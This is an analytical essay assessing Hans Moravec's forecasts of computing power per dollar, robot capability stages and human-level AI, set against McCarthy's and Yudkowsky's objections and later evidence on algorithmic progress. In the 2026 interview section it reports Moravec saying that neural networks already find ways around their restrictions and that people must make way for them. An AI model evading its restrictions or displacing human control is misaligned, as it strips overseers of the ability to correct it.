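| 1999 | Robots with the mind of a human | 10^14 | – | 2040 |
| 2003 | Robots with the mind of a lizard | 10^10 | – | 2020 |
| 2003 | Robots with the mind of a mouse | 3 × 10^11 | – | About 2033 |
| 2003 | Robots with the mind of a human | 10^14 | – | Before 2050 |

The summary printed above the 1999 article gives 2050 for robots that rival people, although the text gives 2040.

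Until 1988, Moravec's predicted date for parity kept getting later. After that it stayed at about 2030, even though the goal rose from 10^13 operations for $10,000 to 10^14 for $1,000, a hundred times as much computing per dollar. Moravec explained that his estimate for the brain had risen tenfold when he began comparing it with the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, and that figures from the 1990s showed computers getting cheaper faster than before.

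Moravec based his forecast of smart machines by 2010 on a comparison with evolution. In the 1978 essay, he counted 300 million years from the first neurons to worms, about as long again to simple vertebrates, and 300 million more to people. Technology had electronic switches by 1920 and computers by 1950, and he expected semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so he added another 30 years. In 2003 he used the same rate, ten million years of evolution to one year of engineering, and got a date of about 2038. He now placed machines 350 million years behind people, up from about 300 million in 1978.

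### Extrapolating computing power per dollar

For *Mind Children*, Moravec spent months in libraries working out how much calculation a dollar had bought over the previous century, according to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026). He covered everything from clerks using pencil and paper to mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and silicon chips. He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. Then he drew a horizontal line for the brain and looked for where the two crossed.

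In numbers, the calculation is:

year of parity = starting year + doubling time × number of doublings needed

A thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings and a millionfold gap about twenty.

In the 1978 essay, Moravec estimated that matching a brain would take a million typical research computers, each doing a million instructions per second. A $10 million supercomputer was a hundred times as fast, so 10,000 of those would be enough, at a cost of $100 billion. The price of computing had fallen tenfold every five years since the 1950s. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 10,000 in 20 years, bringing the cost down to $10 million.

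To bring the price down from $10 million to a year's salary, Moravec also counted on special circuits. He estimated that if engineers could wire a computer's parts for one job, they would have about a thousand times the power of the finished general-purpose machine. A full thousandfold gain would cut the price to $10,000.

By 1999 the starting point had improved a good deal. *Rise of the Robots* mentions a new Apple laptop that did more than 500 MIPS and cost $1,600, which is roughly 300 MIPS for $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS at that price takes about 320,000 times as much, or 18 doublings. Moravec had observed three different doubling times, and they lead to very different dates:

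| Doubling time | When Moravec observed it | Date for 10^14 operations per second at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Before 1980 | About 2036 |
| 18 months | 1980s | About 2026 |
| 12 months | 1990s | About 2017 |

Moravec wrote in the article that the millionfold gap between a typical PC and a brain would take 30 or 40 years to close "at the present pace". At the pace he had just reported for the 1990s, it would have taken 20 years. His estimate fits the slower rates of earlier decades, so he was either hedging or being careless.

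Moravec knew in 1998 that many engineers expected the trend to end. He replied that they had said the same in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide, and that the solutions had already existed in research laboratories. He guessed that devices exploiting quantum effects would take over next. They didn't, and processor clock speeds rose little after the mid-2000s. The trend continued mostly because manufacturers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at once, especially on graphics chips.

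### Hardware

Moravec's hardware forecasts were good from early on, if we accept the brain estimate he was using at the time. In 1978 he expected 10^12 operations per second to cost $10 million by about 2000. This was very close: in his 1998 paper, he put the largest supercomputers of the day at a few million MIPS, or a few times 10^12 instructions per second, for tens of millions of dollars. But by then he had raised his estimate of the computing power a brain needed a hundredfold.

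Moravec's forecast from the late 1970s was roughly right about the date. The first computer to reach 10^12 FLOP/s was ASCI Red, which Intel finished in 1997 for Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Moravec had hoped for such a machine in this kind of laboratory, but physicists used it to simulate nuclear weapons. In 1998 he also correctly predicted that supercomputers would pass 10^14 FLOP/s within a decade, and IBM's Blue Gene/L did so in 2005.

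Moravec's forecasts for affordable machines missed in both directions. The human-equivalent computer he had forecast for a year's salary did not exist in 2000, when that much money bought roughly a hundredth of the 10^12 operations per second he had specified. His 1988 forecast was too pessimistic. In 2009 AMD sold a graphics card that did 2.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision for $379. Four of them exceeded 10^13 FLOP/s for about $1,500, so the 10^13 he had forecast for $10,000 arrived at least 11 years early.

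The 1998 forecast of 10^14 for $1,000 is the one people usually check, and the answer depends on what counts as an operation:

| Operation counted | 10^14 per second for about $10,000 | 10^14 per second for about $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP at 16 bits | 2017 | 2018 |
| FLOP at 32 bits | By 2017, with nine gaming cards | Not by 2025, when it cost about $2,000 |
| Ordinary instruction on a desktop processor | Not yet | Not yet |

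The 16-bit dates are those of two Nvidia chips. The V100 cost about $10,000 in 2017, and the RTX 2080 Ti started at $999 in 2018, though most buyers paid more. The RTX 2080 Ti does about 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s in its fastest mode and half that if it adds up the results at 32 bits.

The first gaming card to reach 10^14 operations per second using 32-bit arithmetic throughout was the RTX 5090, which had a list price of $1,999 in January 2025. American consumer prices had roughly doubled since Moravec's 1998 forecast, so that was about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. At 64 bits, the precision scientists use for most simulations, a $1,000 gaming card reaches only about 10^12. These are maximum speeds, and real programs often reach half of them or less. The prices are for the card alone, without the rest of the computer.

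Low-precision arithmetic is a fair test of this forecast because Moravec's estimate for the brain rests on finding edges in pictures, and 8 bits are enough to record how bright a point is. Finding edges also means repeating the same simple sum at a million points, which is close to what graphics chips were designed for. But a 16-core desktop processor of the mid-2020s runs programs full of branching decisions at perhaps 250,000 MIPS, which is 400 times too slow. That speed is about a thousand times what $1,000 bought in 1999, so the doubling time has been about two and a half years. At that rate the remaining gap would close in the 2040s.

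Memory has fallen much further behind. In 1998 Moravec also specified 100 million megabytes of memory, and his forecast of cheap machines in the 2020s included it. The RTX 2080 Ti has 11,000 megabytes, about 1/9,000 of that. Making up the difference with ordinary computer memory would have cost a few hundred thousand dollars in 2024. No $1,000 machine has the speed and memory he specified, though his memory figure may be more than a machine needs, since nobody knows how much of what the synapses store matters.

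A correct date for reaching 10^14 is a correct date for matching the brain only if 10^14 is a good estimate of the brain's computing power. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is closer, the 2018 card is ten times too slow.

Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. He argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. This turned out to be wrong. Companies trained their language models on far more expensive machines, because they can sell the use of one trained model to millions of customers. He came close to seeing this in the same paper, where he described large computers at the factory that would do the learning for robots and copy the results into all of them.

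### Robots

The robot forecasts can be compared with real machines stage by stage:

| Stage | Power Moravec allowed | Date he gave | Machines at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guppy: finds its way reliably through unfamiliar places | 1,000 MIPS | By 2009, later by 2013 | Vacuum cleaners that map rooms; driverless carts in some factories and hospitals |
| Lizard: does almost any simple chore | 5,000 MIPS, later 10,000 | 2010, later 2020 | Research robots that do a few chores slowly; separate products for vacuuming and mowing |
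| Mouse: learns from its successes and mistakes | 100,000 MIPS, later 300,000 | About 2033 | Not yet due |
| Monkey: rehearses actions in a simulated world | 5 million MIPS | About 2030, if this is the "conscious" machine of 1995 | Not yet due |
| Human | 100 million MIPS | 2040, or before 2050 | Not yet due |

The guppy stage arrived close to its predicted date. In 1999 and 2003, Moravec described a small vacuum cleaner that would learn its way around a home and return to a dock to recharge. In 2010, the American company Neato began selling a robot vacuum that mapped rooms with a laser. Moravec's own company, Seegrid, came to sell self-driving trucks that moved loads around warehouses, guided by cameras.

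Moravec reported that customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. He thought six months without trouble was the least they would accept. Both articles, published four years apart, put utility robots that met this standard "less than a decade away".

The lizard stage did not arrive in 2010. Moravec had predicted a person-sized machine that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. The closest was the PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot that the Californian laboratory Willow Garage sold for $400,000. Researchers at Berkeley got one to fold 50 towels it had not seen before. This was impressive at the time, but each towel took about 25 minutes.

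By Moravec's own figures, lack of computing power does not explain the delay. The PR2's 16 processor cores together did well over 100,000 MIPS, at least twenty times what he had allowed for a lizard and about what he had allowed for a mouse. He had written in *Rise of the Robots* that his assumption would be in doubt if robots still lacked some skill once they had enough computing power for the whole brain. He could answer that he had underrated lizards, and he did double their figure in 2003, but the PR2 had at least ten times even the doubled figure.

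Moravec missed the revised date of 2020 too, and the robots that tidied unfamiliar kitchens in 2025 were still research machines. Rodney Brooks, who makes dated predictions and grades them every January, does not expect faster progress. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026), he predicted in 2018 that no robot before 2028 would help old people with a range of physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. In 2026 he saw no general-purpose solution coming. He also expects no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, which is later than 2040, Moravec's date for a robot with a human mind. Brooks, grading himself, says his predictions have been slightly too optimistic overall.

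The animal ladder is a poor scale for present-day robots, because their abilities fall on different rungs. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg says robots can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person, but are not close to people in dexterity. Abilities have also arrived in a different order from the one Moravec expected. He thought the first universal robots would follow fixed programs, the next generation would learn, and the one after that would explain its actions, such as why it had put candles on the table. In 2026 robots learned most of their skills from examples, and a language model connected to a camera could answer a question like the one about the candles, but laying the table was harder.

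### General ability

Moravec forecast "truly smart machines" by 2010. This is his only forecast of general ability whose date has passed, and it was wrong. The most impressive AI system of the time was probably Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in early 2011. Watson could do little except answer quiz questions, although its servers were capable of about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, nearly Moravec's estimate for a whole brain.

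By late 2026 machines had much of what people would once have called human intelligence. They could hold a conversation on almost any subject, solve nearly all of the research-level problems in FrontierMath and work out the rules of unfamiliar video games. People still had to direct longer work. In September 2026 OpenAI said its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set the priorities.

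Moravec's goal for 2040 was a freely moving machine with the intellect of a human being. No such machine existed in 2026, and work on free movement and on human-level intellect was at very different stages. A robot that can prove theorems but can't dress a child or repair a tap would meet the goal only under a generous interpretation. In a vote at a 2026 robotics conference that Goldberg attended, most of the engineers doubted that humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050. This doesn't directly contradict Moravec's date, because replacing workers requires more than intellect.

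The order of events fits Moravec's paradox better than it fits his timetable for robots. The timetable put human thought last, after decades of robots at the level of lizards, mice and monkeys. But machines did research mathematics before they could do the chores he expected of a lizard-stage robot, which matches his picture of a flood that covers theorem proving before hand-eye coordination.

Moravec also expected machines to start improving themselves once they reached human level, and to leave people far behind. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects such an "intelligence explosion" to begin in 2027, more than a decade before Moravec's date for humanlike robots.

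### Judging him by the 1998 paper

The main forecast in Moravec's 1998 paper is about hardware, the subject on which he was most reliable, and it allows a range of a whole decade. The paper gives no date for a robot that can do chores. In 1999 he predicted one by 2010, and that forecast failed. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list of interview questions prepared in April 2026, treats his "vindication" as settled, which is easiest to believe for someone who has read only the 1998 paper.

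Of the forecasts that had come due by 2026, Moravec was right or early on the price of a given amount of computation in all but one or two cases, but wrong about every date for smart machines or for robots that could do general chores. A reader who takes the 1998 paper as a forecast of AI gives him credit for his predictions about what machines would be able to do because he did well on the price of computation.

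The paper also benefits from Moravec's earlier mistakes. He had already raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold since the 1970s. Without the last tenfold increase, his date would have been much too late, because computers passed 10^13 operations per second for $1,000 several years before the 2020s. Progress in hardware doesn't show that 10^14 is the right estimate for the brain.

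### The 2026 interview

In a July 2026 interview for *New York* magazine, Dan Kagan-Kans asked Moravec whether the prediction in his 1988 book still held. Moravec answered that things were more or less on track and that it would not take very long. Infobae gives the predicted date as 2028.

Kagan-Kans argued that Moravec's estimate of past computing power was crude, that his estimate of the brain's capacity was dubious, and that progress since 1988 had been uneven. Even so, he called Moravec's emphasis on computing power brilliant and thought the prediction had turned out to be accurate.

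The lines on Moravec's 1988 chart represented computing power, and they had crossed by 2009 at the $10,000 price he later recalled. If machines reach general human ability in 2028, he will have the year right, but the crossing he expected to bring it about will have happened nearly two decades earlier.

Moravec admitted that he had been wrong about neural networks, and he was surprised at how quickly they learned to pass for human in conversation. Huxiu reports that he concludes from this that people cannot expect to keep the networks within limits, because nobody wrote the networks' abilities into them. He told Kagan-Kans that the networks were already finding ways around their restrictions, and that people would have to make way for them.

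## Whether ability follows computing power

Moravec used the falling price of computing power to predict when intelligent machines would arrive. This method works only if ability arrives soon after the hardware for it, as he believed. If suitable hardware can exist for decades before anyone knows how to program it, the year in which a $1,000 computer matches a brain's computing power is a poor guide to when machines will think.

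Moravec argued for this belief while he was still McCarthy's student at Stanford. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he blamed the disappointing progress of AI on computers that were about a million times too slow.

### The 1976 essay

Moravec began with animals, noting that octopuses, birds and mammals evolved their intelligence separately. He described a filmed octopus that worked out, after many failures, how to uncork a bowl with a lobster inside. He also reported that crows can recognise up to seven objects without counting, while people manage three or four. He reasoned that if blind evolution had produced intelligence several times, engineers should be able to do it without a deep theory. He thought the common feature of the cleverest animals was a nervous system of about 100 billion neurons.

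The animals don't fit that rule very well. Biologists have since counted only about 2 billion neurons in a raven. Moravec noted that killer whales have brains seven times the size of a person's, and he accepted that people are therefore probably not the most intelligent animals individually, though McCarthy thought they probably were.

Moravec estimated the shortage of computing power in two ways, one of them based on vision. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation, such as finding edges, so he assumed it performs 1,000 such operations on each picture. At ten pictures a second, it would perform 10,000 operations a second. The laboratory's PDP-10 computer took 160 seconds to perform one operation on a picture of a million points, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He then divided this figure by ten, because a program can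 skip parts of the picture.

Moravec's other estimate used information theory, measuring computing power by how many different states a system could reach in a given time. If each of 40 billion neurons can switch on or off every millisecond, the brain generates 4 × 10^13 bits a second, and he put the PDP-10 at no more than 10^7. That makes the brain a few million times as powerful, which he rounded to a million. The two estimates roughly agree, but this is partly luck, because one covers only vision and the other covers the whole nervous system.

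Moravec claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. Instead, they spent years looking for shortcuts that might not exist. With more power, they could try rival methods, keep whatever worked, and use the improved programs to help write better ones. He argued that aircraft designers had similarly refined their wings most effectively after they had engines strong enough to get clumsy aeroplanes off the ground.

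Moravec didn't think a roomful of fast processors would be enough. Much of the essay describes a network through which any processor could message any other, and versions of the programming languages Lisp and Algol that could divide work among the processors.

The essay also contains one of Moravec's worst forecasts. He estimated that a million small computers at $1,000 each would match a person, and that the price of that much power would fall from $1 billion to $1 million by about 1986. By his own later figures, $10,000 bought about 1 MIPS in the mid-1980s, so $1 million bought about 100 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of what he had predicted.

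### McCarthy's answer

McCarthy (1976) replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a file dated 17 days after the essay. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough.

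McCarthy's best argument used Moravec's own numbers. If a picture needs 1,000 operations and each takes 160 seconds, the PDP-10 should be able to process it in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. If computers lacked only speed, the machine should see as well as a person, but very slowly. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and the laboratory's newer machine would need only nine hours. McCarthy concluded that Moravec should be able to demonstrate the brute-force solution to vision. He rejected as "simply false" the claim that such solutions were known for most AI problems.

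Moravec had a reasonable answer to part of this. A researcher who waits 44 hours for each picture can test fewer than 200 a year, and the PDP-10 didn't have enough memory for a picture of a million points. Moravec wrote in his 1998 paper that evidence about more demanding vision programs was lacking because "research careers are too short, and computer memories too small". Too little computing power can therefore also keep researchers from developing new ideas. McCarthy's challenge refutes the claim that researchers already had the programs, but it doesn't rule out that faster machines would have helped to find them.

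McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power, so the two men disagreed less than their slogans suggest. McCarthy was mostly talking about what an ideal program could do on an old computer, while Moravec was talking about what would get researchers to a working program soonest. Moravec's predicted dates depend only on the route researchers actually take.

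McCarthy kept his view for the next three decades. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He reported that most AI researchers believed human-level intelligence required new fundamental ideas, and concluded that nobody could predict when it would come.

His position is hard to defend for vision. Ten pictures a second, each with a million points, add up to 10 million points a second. A 1-MIPS computer can execute only one instruction for every ten points, so it can't even read the whole picture. A program could ignore most of the points, but deciding which ones to ignore also takes computation. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec allowed that the belief that hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, but he called it "preposterous for sensing".

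Nobody can show that McCarthy was wrong about reasoning, because nobody can prove that a short enough program doesn't exist. But nobody has come close to writing one. DeepSeek-V3 does about four million operations in the time a 1-MIPS computer takes to execute one instruction.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In his essay, Moravec wrote that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, yet he called the results "embarrassingly sparse" without explaining the discrepancy. If ability follows computing power, the results should have improved as well.

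In 1998 Moravec explained this by distinguishing the computers companies sold from the ones AI researchers used. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful, but AI researchers kept moving to cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Price | Power, by Moravec's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | That of a supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
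| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1994 | – | – | 30 MIPS |
| 1998 | – | – | 500 MIPS |

Researchers' computing power grew more in the early years than Moravec suggested. A PDP-1 did about 100,000 additions a second, so their machines became roughly ten times faster before the 1970s. That was still very little compared with the gains elsewhere.

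Moravec's explanation was mostly about funding. In the 1950s governments and companies expected great benefits from AI, and its few laboratories had the largest computers of the day. The first programs disappointed their sponsors, but the Soviet launch of Sputnik had made the American government wary of another surprise, so it kept paying for medium-sized machines. Military support fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended, and laboratories had to keep using old equipment. Funding recovered somewhat in the 1980s, but more groups shared it. Moravec pointed out in 2000 that nuclear weapons laboratories had kept buying new supercomputers throughout this period.

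After 1990, computer prices could hardly fall further, and the power available to each program began to double every year. Programs that read printed text show the change. In the late 1980s, on computers of about 10 MIPS, they relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

Speech recognition improved at about the same time. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which could recognize speech from any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with special circuits that added another 100 MIPS. It also used statistical models of how words sound, and it learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. The hardware, the method and the recordings arrived together, so we can't tell from Sphinx II's success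 which of them had been limiting speech recognition.

The same goes for the 1990s as a whole, when researchers gained cheaper cameras, larger disks and much more digital text along with faster processors. In the earlier decades, cause and effect are also hard to separate. By Moravec's own account, sponsors lost interest because AI had produced so little, so poor results helped to keep the computers small, even if small computers also contributed to the poor results.

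Moravec's best evidence that ability follows computing power is chess, an exception within AI. Most of the field had about 1 MIPS for three decades, but chess programs attracted publicity, so companies such as IBM, Cray and AT&T lent their best machines to run them. Between 1956 and 1997, the best chess programs rose from a rating of about 800, a beginner's level, to more than 2,700. This comparison is better than one between decades because it covers two parts of the same field over the same years.

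Still, chess has simple rules, and every game ends in a clear result, so programmers could easily tell whether a change had helped. Vision researchers with the same computers might have made less progress. Oil companies and analysts of satellite photographs also had large machines. Their work would make a fairer comparison, but Moravec noted that they kept their results secret.

The towel-folding PR2 is evidence against the stronger version of Moravec's thesis, since it had ample computing power by his own figures. Machines can therefore have enough computing power for a skill many years before they acquire it, even for the kind of skill where he thought computing power mattered most.

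### What chess says about the brain

Moravec also used chess to support his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second in 1997, and chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions for each position:

200 million positions × 16,000 instructions = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions a second, or about 3 million MIPS

This is the thirtieth of a brain that Moravec found it plausible for Kasparov to apply to chess.

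The inference has one equation and two unknowns:

power of the brain × share of it useful for chess = 3 million MIPS

A brain of 10 million MIPS with 30% of its computing power useful for chess would fit equally well, as would one of 10 billion MIPS with 0.03% useful, and nobody has measured the actual share.

Moravec's comparison also depends on his choice of the world champion. On his chart, chess programs gained about 1,900 rating points while the number of moves they could explore grew ten-millionfold, or about 80 points for each doubling. By that rough rule, a club player rated 1,500 would match a computer of about 100 MIPS, a millionth of Moravec's figure for the brain, even though the club player's brain is about as large as Kasparov's. Moravec did say that hardly anyone but Kasparov could reach a thirtieth of that figure, but then the fraction applies to one exceptional player and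 is a poor guide to brains in general.

Strong chess also turned out to need far less than 3 million MIPS. McCarthy thought that chess programs substituted computation for understanding, and he complained that holding competitions between them was like geneticists racing fruit flies instead of studying heredity. In 2007 he predicted that better understanding would allow human-level programs to do far less computation. Two years later Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, a result that corresponded to a rating of about 2,900. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth as many as Deep Blue. At Moravec's figure of 16,000 instructions per position, that is about 320 MIPS.

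McCarthy was right that a better program could replace most of Deep Blue's computation. Moravec could point out that the brute-force machine came 12 years before such a program, and that programmers improved their methods by testing them on faster and faster computers. Chess therefore supports Moravec's thesis about the order of events, but not his estimate of the brain's computing power.

Go supports Moravec's view more clearly. McCarthy blamed the weakness of Go programs on a missing mechanism: people divide the board into separate fights, analyse each and then consider how they interact. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, though its programmers had not written such a mechanism. It learned from human games and from millions of games against itself, which took a great deal of computing power, but its success also depended on new methods of learning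 and search.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that computing power matters but denies that anyone can use it to date AI. In 2021 he made the case in an imaginary conversation with the Moravec of 1988. He argued that the date depends on these factors:

- how much computing power is available, which a graph may predict
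- how fast researchers learn how minds work and how to build them
- how much computing power a mind takes, given what researchers know at the time

Machine ability depends on both computing power and researchers' methods, and Moravec's graph covers only computing power. Suppose the graph correctly predicts 10^14 operations per second in 2020, with the price of computing falling tenfold every five years. If researchers' methods are good enough to need only 10^10, the hardware arrived in 2000. If their methods are so poor that they need 10^20, it arrives in 2050, so even a perfect hardware forecast leaves a 50-year range of possible dates.

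Yudkowsky also argued that a good program should need less computation than the brain. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, so when a person recognises something in half a second, the brain can go through only about a hundred steps in sequence. It makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence, and a fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one much more easily than the reverse. The figure for the brain would then be closer to an upper limit on the computation a machine needs than to the minimum.

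Moravec's defenders reply that Yudkowsky judged him by the wrong date. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010, when supercomputers were due to reach 10^13 operations per second. The defenders argue that Moravec thought progress depended on the computers most researchers could afford, which points to his later date for cheap machines. Another participant in that discussion doubted that the 1988 chart shows which date Moravec meant. But Moravec wrote in his 1998 paper that AI research would have to wait until the power became affordable, which supports the defenders.

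This reading rescues the date but ties it to Moravec's mistaken belief that AI would have to wait for cheap machines.

Moravec dismissed the neural network research being done down the corridor from him, so his defenders are too generous when they also credit him with foreseeing AI modelled on the brain.

Moravec's 1976 essay contains a better defence. Yudkowsky treats knowledge and computing power as separate factors, but Moravec expected researchers to learn faster once they could run more experiments. If so, growth in computing power also implies some growth in knowledge, though Moravec offered no way to calculate how much. Yudkowsky's objection therefore holds against predictions of precise dates, but is weaker against the looser claim that large gains in ability were likely in the decades when computing power passed the plausible estimates for the brain.

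### How better software moves the date

Moravec knew that the computing power a task needs depends on the program. In 1976 he estimated that the vision operations he had timed would need 10 to 100 times as many computers if programmers wrote them in a convenient but slow form of Lisp, and far fewer if engineers rewired the machines for the job. At the rate he assumed, tenfold every five years, using this Lisp would delay the date by five to ten years.

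Researchers now measure such gains as algorithmic progress, meaning software improvements that achieve the same result with less computation. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain each year.

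In December 2025, Ho and other colleagues used a different method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put many tests on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test, then checked how much computation it took to reach a given point on the scale in different years. Albanie (2025), who took part in the project, compares its result to an IQ score in *Reflections on 2025*. The project's estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

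Aaron Scher of MIRI got a much higher figure in the same month. He suggested that the computation needed to match an ability that some model already has might be falling as much as 60-fold a year. Companies that are catching up can use better data than the pioneers had, and they can train small models on the answers of large ones. His figure is therefore a better guide to how quickly an ability spreads than to when it will first appear.

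The difference between these rates matters a great deal. Suppose that a machine at a given price is a thousand times too slow for some task, and that hardware doubles in speed every two years:

| Yearly gain from software | Time until the machine can do the task |
|---|---|
| None | 20 years |
| 2.8-fold | 5 years |
| 60-fold | About 19 months |

These estimates are for training, while Moravec's dates concern the computing power needed to run a finished mind, and the efficiency of training and running may improve at different rates. Still, the estimates make it hard to treat any fixed number of operations as the threshold for human ability, because the threshold falls every year, at a rate researchers disagree about.

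The graphics card that reached 10^14 operations per second for about $1,000 in 2018 couldn't hold a sensible conversation at the time, because no program existed that would have let it. By 2024 the same card could do so fairly well by running small language models. The improvement came from the software, which companies had trained on thousands of more powerful chips.

Software gains also depend partly on hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the gain it could explain to the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind present-day language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation used, so the switch would have saved much less computation on small computers. Moravec made a similar point about experiments when he said that some ideas look good only on a big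 enough machine.

### Neglect and revival

According to Infobae, Moravec's *Mind Children* at first got little attention beyond a favourable review in *The New Yorker*, and he was later mentioned mainly in obscure internet forums. Many people went looking for him after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

By then others had reached similar conclusions from newer evidence. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued that general methods that use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge, in areas including chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He thought researchers find this lesson bitter because it makes their cleverest work obsolete.

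Moravec gave dates for human-level machines but expected hand-designed modules, an approach Sutton warned against. Sutton recommended search and learning instead, and gave no date. The success of large neural networks supports both of them on computing power, but only Sutton on method.

Albanie, who works on testing AI models, calls their shared idea the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to the 1976 essay. He came to believe it in early 2021, when a simple system trained with far more computation beat the specialised computer vision networks he had spent months designing at Oxford. He now expects new hardware to bring further large gains, and warns that people who bet against Moravec have tended to miss the big trends in AI. But Moravec's predictions of smart machines and a robot that could do the chores by 2010 were wrong.

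The pseudonymous writer Gwern became interested in Moravec after writing *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay arguing that larger neural networks would keep gaining new abilities. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, which he prepared with help from language models, he asks why hardly anyone believed Moravec's forecasts until a few years ago, and whether some experiment or proof had been missing.

Moravec could only compare decades in which programs changed along with computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI kept the type of program the same and varied the computation, the data and the size of the network. As long as neither of the other two ran short, each tenfold increase in computation reduced the error in predicting text by about 11%, over a range of more than a millionfold. This is much stronger evidence than the 1-MIPS plateau that computing power by itself improves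 performance. But the result applies to predicting text, and we can't tell from a smaller error which abilities a model will gain, or in what year.

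## Adding up the computation of all machines and all people

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips capable of about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If a human brain is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, the figure Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough to match one, those chips matched about 20 million brains, or 0.25% of humanity. By that measure, the Moravecian transition, when the total computation of machines exceeds that of human brains, was still far off. But the stock of chips had tripled in a year, and at that rate it would match all human brains in about five and a half years.

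None of Moravec's dated forecasts covers the combined computation of all machines or all people. He came closest in his essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), where he estimated that 10^28 bits of memory would hold everyone alive and their surroundings, but he gave no date for this. Kurzweil and others extended the argument from one brain to all human brains.

The comparison comes down to one ratio:

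ratio = (installed machine FLOP/s × share in use) ÷ (population × FLOP/s per brain)

The transition happens when the ratio of machine computation to human computation reaches 1. Suppose 20 million H100-equivalents run at half their top speed, for a total of 10^22 FLOP/s. If each person's brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, 8.2 billion people total 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP/s, so the ratio is about 0.0012.

Population is the only one of these numbers known well. The estimate of the total computing capacity of installed AI chips is probably right to within a factor of two, the share of that capacity in use is uncertain by a factor of a few, and the computation per brain is uncertain by a factor of thousands or more. Chip makers quote a chip's top speed, while many brain estimates start from how often neurons fire on average, so a ratio that leaves out the share in use often compares peak machine computation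 with average brain computation.

### The world's computers from 1986 to 2015

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López made a detailed inventory in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011). They added up personal computers, game consoles, phones, servers, supercomputers and pocket calculators, and also special-purpose chips. AI Impacts (2016) quotes the totals from a follow-up paper:

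| Year | Instructions per second, all devices | Number of brains at Moravec's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 7.3 × 10^14 | 7 |
| 1993 | 2.25 × 10^16 | 225 |
| 2000 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 18,000 |
| 2007 | 1.96 × 10^20 | About 2 million |

Hilbert and López made their own comparison with a single brain, counting only general-purpose computers. They considered the 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second that these computers could carry out in 2007 roughly comparable to a brain's maximum of 10^17 nerve impulses a second. That maximum assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, all firing 1,000 times a second, which real neurons never do together. Taken literally, it makes the world's general-purpose computers equal to 64 brains, compared with 64,000 using Moravec's figure.

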